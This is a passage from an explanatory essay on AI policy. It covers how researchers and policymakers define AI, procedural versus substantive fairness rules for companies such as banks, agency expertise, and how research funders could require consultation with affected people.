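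A loose term like "AI" can bring researchers together, but officials need a more precise one to decide which systems a law covers. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) quotes the view that the lack of an accepted definition "probably has helped the field to grow". But its surveys of AI researchers and analysis of policy documents found that researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while policymakers tended to compare systems with human thinking and behaviour. A law based on that comparison could miss simple software already in use. In an earlier study, city employees hadn't counted automatic licence plate readers as AI.

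### Prescribing a procedure

One compromise is to prescribe how a company must decide what is fair without dictating the answer, as the European draft standard on bias does. A regulator could also require a bank to hear from people it refused and to publish its reasons. This approach suits problems that vary between settings and lets methods improve without a new law.

Edelman's research on complaints procedures is a warning about this approach, which also relies on procedures. The law professor Ari Waldman found a similar problem in privacy, where companies produced extensive documentation but protected people only weakly. Ahlawat and colleagues, who cite his work, therefore want legislators to set more specific fairness requirements in addition to procedures, with real penalties. A regulator could combine the two by setting a threshold that triggers an investigation but doesn't decide its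 outcome, as the four-fifths rule was meant to do. It could also let outside researchers rerun a sample of the tests, so that good documentation alone wouldn't be enough.

People outside the company also need the expertise to judge its answers. Mulligan and Bamberger (2026) draw on Biden administration initiatives to argue for letting agencies that know each sector lead, hiring more technical staff and involving the public throughout. For Europe, experts quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* recommend that the standards organisations continue their work while the Commission writes some specifications itself through a more open public process. Both proposals would cost money and take time, and the American one depends on agencies keeping their staff when the government changes.

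Research funders could try a smaller version sooner. Just Security suggests that they encourage projects to produce frameworks that both lawyers and engineers can use. A funder that now asks for "socio-technical" work could also require applicants to speak to people affected by a system before choosing a metric, and to report what they changed as a result. Applicants could choose between interviews, workshops and fieldwork, but reviewers should check that the budget covers the method they choose.
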